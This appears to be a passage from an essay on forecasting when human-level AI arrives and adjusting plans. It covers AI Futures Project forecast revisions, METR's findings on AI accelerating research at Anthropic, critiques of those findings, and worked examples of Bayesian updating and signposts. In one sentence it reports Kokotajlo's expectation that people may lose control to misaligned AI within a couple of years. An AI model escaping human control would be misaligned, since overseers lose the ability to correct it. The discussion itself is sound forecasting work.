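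Anthropic is also trying a rule of waiting 14 days before it uses a new leading model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend it.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

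These are Lifland's median estimates, and they are very uncertain. They assume that the waiting period stays in force while AI progress accelerates. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

A waiting period does more than the training delay because it applies again to each new model, which slows the loop in which AI helps build better AI. It also has option value, because a company that has practised waiting 14 days will find it easier to wait 90. Lifland counts this practice as a benefit.

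The training delay is a weak emergency measure if judged by the number of days lost. It looks better as a no-regret action, because stronger security is useful whenever human-level AI arrives and the delay shortens one company's lead by a few weeks. How much it helps depends mainly on what Anthropic does with the six weeks, which an estimate of lost days doesn't measure.

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further, by pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. They would probably still disagree if they had the same forecast, because they would put different payoffs in the table. The AI Futures Project expects safe superintelligence to take many years of extra work, while Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very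 small.

### What Kokotajlo and Erdil agree on

Kokotajlo and Erdil have different forecasts, but they argued less than Patel had expected when he hosted their November debate. Both thought the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well is likely to require a global treaty.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about emergency measures. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Kokotajlo thinks that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years. Their different forecasts explain part of this, but they also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice.

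Under the invented payoffs, two people with different forecasts can partly agree on what to do. Suppose one gives early arrival a 20% chance and the other gives it 55%, and both divide the rest between middle and late arrival as before. At 20%, the slow investment is worth 6.7, the no-regret action 5 and the emergency measure 1.7. At 55%, the emergency measure is worth 5.3, the no-regret action 5 and the slow investment 3.8. Each person's first choice is the other's last, but both rank the no-regret action second, so they could start on it together while still disagreeing about the emergency measure.

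## Revising the forecast and the plan as evidence arrives

Forecasts of human-level AI go out of date quickly, and plans based on them may then need to change. The AI Futures Project is a good case study because it changed its dates four times between December 2025 and November 2026 and explained each change. The revisions moved the dates both earlier and later, and the evidence behind the last one surprised the group.

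### Four revisions in a year

Until November, the group mostly forecast when the "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a less demanding milestone than the superhuman AI researcher, because research also involves deciding what to try.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
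|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | The same | METR's report on Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's December revision moved the dates three to five years later, mainly because the group had built a better model. In the announcement, one of the forecasters admitted that the model conflicted with their intuition about where things were heading. The forecaster decided that the intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model.

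By April, METR had improved its measurements of time horizons and tested several new models. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he used his own judgment to change this to one-year tasks. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so on a steady four-month trend this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

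The group disliked depending so much on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, thought the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028.

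Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods and became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, which made their agreement weaker evidence than it looked. The AI Futures Project warned that its members might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views, though they had mostly tried to choose them before looking at the results. The three authors still disagreed by decades about how late the automated coder might arrive. Each gave it a 10% chance of arriving by some point in the first half of 2027, but the date by which they gave it a 90% chance was April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

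In August the group also decided that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until then it hadn't thought much about whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown. The assumptions behind the forecasts may therefore have changed slightly between April and August, as well as the dates.

### The evidence from inside Anthropic

METR staff then spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

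The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

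Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (The arithmetic is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.)

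That is a bigger effect than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double:

1. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which AI isn't speeding up. Better algorithms therefore have to arrive two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
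3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today may be about ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

### What a surprise says about the model

Less than three months before METR's report, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was below 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive version. He had also put only a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029, and the whole group now thinks one is likely in 2027.

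When something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the forecaster may have been unlucky, or the model may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model that gives some result a 4% chance, and 10% confident in a rival model that gives it a 30% chance. Once the result occurs, the two models' weights are 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030, so confidence in the first model should fall to about 55%.

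One of the new forecasts from Lifland and colleagues still comes from the old model. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding progress up by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. This is a sound way to update if the model is right and only its inputs were uncertain. But if the model is wrong, the remaining futures are odd cases, and their dates may not mean much.

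The group also used simpler methods that don't need the full model. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. Faults in the model affect these methods less, though most still rely on recent data from one company.

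Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. Until the mistake is identified, the surprise is a reason both to move the forecast earlier and to widen it. Something the model leaves out may be speeding AI up, and that effect could continue or stop. METR's estimate could also be too high. If the true value is 1.3, the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24.

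### The case for a smaller revision

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed its findings, but later had second thoughts. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are revising their forecasts too quickly.

Tadepalli first objects that METR studied the automation of AI research, which is only part of the way to superintelligence. People with long timelines usually expect the delay to come after AI research is automated, for example because it takes time to collect data on other kinds of work. METR's report is no reason for them to change their minds about that delay.

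In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts a model from the AI Futures Project, and the results show how much this step could matter. The adapted model separates judging which small experiments will work at full scale from judging whether the results have any real value. In the model, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything arrives in June 2027 if AI improves at both equally fast, but in February 2029 if it improves at the second only a sixth as fast.

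Zvi Mowshowitz surveyed reactions to METR's report shortly before Tadepalli's essay appeared, and answered several of the same points. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz expects the later step to be short because a company with a superhuman AI researcher would use it to build better AI. That may well be true, but Tadepalli questions this assumption, and METR's data can't settle it.

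Tadepalli also thinks part of the acceleration came from extra computing power for experiments. METR found that computing power for training wasn't a big part of the explanation but, according to Tadepalli, did not rule out computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, which would leave a factor of 1.9/1.24, or about 1.5, for everything else, including AI. Tadepalli considers such an increase in experimental computing power very likely, since a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments.

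If that is why Anthropic ran more experiments, AI was still an indirect cause of the acceleration. The distinction matters more for next year's forecast, because a company can move computing power from other work to experiments only until little is left, whereas better AI could keep speeding up research.

After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the trend, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested a related explanation, that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power. If so, later models could return to a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, but thinks that explanation no longer works once Anthropic's internal models are included. Mowshowitz also notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating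 further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Tadepalli's third objection is to the large speed-ups that staff report. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them, or 91% of its experimental computing power, to losing its best models. Tadepalli doubts the researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from these answers that people are working only about 1.3 times as fast.

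This is a better question than how many times more productive people feel. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answers leave out whatever help it gave. OpenAI's experience may also differ from Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly larger than the survey implies. Google DeepMind's recent return to the front of the field also counts against the idea that the company with the best internal AI will pull away, although Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

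Mowshowitz agrees that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. But Mowshowitz thinks many of them are correcting a mistake they should have noticed months earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that AI was speeding up the company's progress by at least 1.5 times. A forecaster who had taken that estimate seriously would have had less to revise in November.

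### How far to move

If a forecaster expects to be more confident next year that human-level AI will arrive early, the forecast should already be higher. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. There is a 25% chance that another company will report a dramatic acceleration next year, which would raise the forecast to 70%. If *x* is the forecast when no such report appears, then:

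0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × *x* = 40%

Solving this gives *x* = 30%, so a forecaster who would raise their estimate to 70% on hearing the news must lower it to 30% on not hearing it. People often forget to lower their estimate because news outlets don't report that nothing happened.

The next move in this example is more likely to be down than up, but the falls are small and the rises are large, so they cancel on average. If a forecaster can predict that the revisions won't cancel, their current forecast leaves out something they already believe. Todd's finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI for 18 months suggests that many people's forecasts did this. The AI Futures Project's three moves towards earlier dates in 2026 are weaker evidence, because three revisions in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way.

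The rule applies to the chance of arrival by a fixed date. A median date can drift even if the forecaster has made no mistake. When someone asked whether another year of data should narrow the AI Futures Project's forecast, the reply was that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up". But signs of slower progress could make a forecast less certain by spreading the probability over many more years.

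### What a quiet year is worth

Years that pass without human-level AI are also evidence. In the example where AI needs one, three or eight more ideas, the chances that it has not arrived after five years are about 29%, 87% and nearly 100%, respectively. The revised chance of each case is its starting chance multiplied by its chance of no arrival, divided by 0.675, the sum of those products across the three cases.

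| Ideas needed | Chance at the start | Start × still waiting | Chance after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.115 | 17% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.261 | 39% |
| 8 | 30% | 0.300 | 44% |

At the start, the median wait was about ten years. After five quiet years, it is about twelve and a half more years, because the remaining possibilities are mostly the slow ones. A single quiet year lowers the one-idea case only from 40% to 34%. Abandoning a short timeline after one such year is therefore an overreaction, but keeping the one-idea case at 40% after five ignores the evidence.

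A year can also count as quiet when AI improves a lot but less than the fastest scenarios required. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt recalled having seen fairly good arguments for very rapid progress that year, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August. The horizon was instead doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but the absence of any very large jump was evidence against the most extreme scenarios.

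### Choosing signposts in advance

A signpost is an observation that a planner decides beforehand will change the forecast or the plan. For example, Greenblatt wrote in the full title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this would "radically shorten" his timelines. He counted the gain as 4x only if Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. He considered this very unlikely, but he had told readers what would change his mind.

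Even a numerical signpost can be hard to read. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic said that it might soon meet the threshold, while Cotra thought that it already had. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, either could be right. People can also notice late that a signpost has been passed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A planner should therefore decide beforehand what to do about a borderline result.

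A foundation with some uncommitted money might choose these signposts for the coming year:

| Signpost | Change to the plan if it happens |
|---|---|
| Outside reviewers find that AI is speeding up progress at least 1.5 times at a second company | Move half the uncommitted money to projects that finish within a year |
| The real tasks that AI completes inside companies become four times as long | Start fewer projects that need more than five years |
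| AI does well for months at work with slow, unclear feedback, such as running a business | Stop counting on a gap of several years between automated research and human-level AI |
| A major government passes a binding limit on AI training | Restart slow projects that had looked too late |

The first tests whether Anthropic is unusual. The second checks benchmarks. Naam finds that from June to October, the length of the tasks AI could complete in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than the popular extrapolations predicted. The third addresses Tadepalli's first objection.

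The last signpost is the hardest to forecast. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have done worse on politics, which increasingly determines what happens. The foundation should probably put a wide range on this signpost and avoid plans that depend on it.

It should also write down how likely each signpost is. If it gives the first a 25% chance and the year ends without that signpost, it can use the calculation above to work out how much to lower its forecast.

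### Review dates and the cost of switching

The AI Futures Project tried to review its forecasts every quarter. Its second review slipped to August because of other work, but it published its November review five days after METR's report. A plan needs fewer reviews than a forecast. The foundation could check its signposts every three months and reconsider its whole plan once a year, or sooner if a signpost is met. At each review, it should record separately how much of any change came from new evidence, a new model and a new definition of the milestone, because only the part from new evidence reflects something learned about the world.

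Changing plans can lose more work than keeping a slightly outdated plan. Suppose a switch takes a team four months of work, and the plan that suits the current forecast produces 25% more than the alternative. The team would need 16 months on the new plan to make up for the switch. A team that switched in December 2025 to a plan for later dates, then switched back in April 2026, would have used eight months of work on the two switches and gained one month's worth of extra output in between.

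One remedy is to use two thresholds. The team could switch to its plan for early arrival when the probability of early arrival passes 55%, and switch back only if it falls below 40%, so that small movements around 50% don't change the plan. But this makes the team slower to respond, which is dangerous when the early date may be only a year away. The team can reduce the delay by redirecting new money and new staff immediately, since that doesn't interrupt work already under way.

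Hedged plans also need less switching when the forecast changes. Mowshowitz rejects both plans that assume the crucial events can't happen in 2027 and plans that assume they will and have no fallback. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, a community of 100 people had 60 working on early arrival. If the chance of early arrival rises from 50% to 60% and the chances of the other dates fall in proportion, the best number for that work rises to 69, so only nine people need to change jobs.
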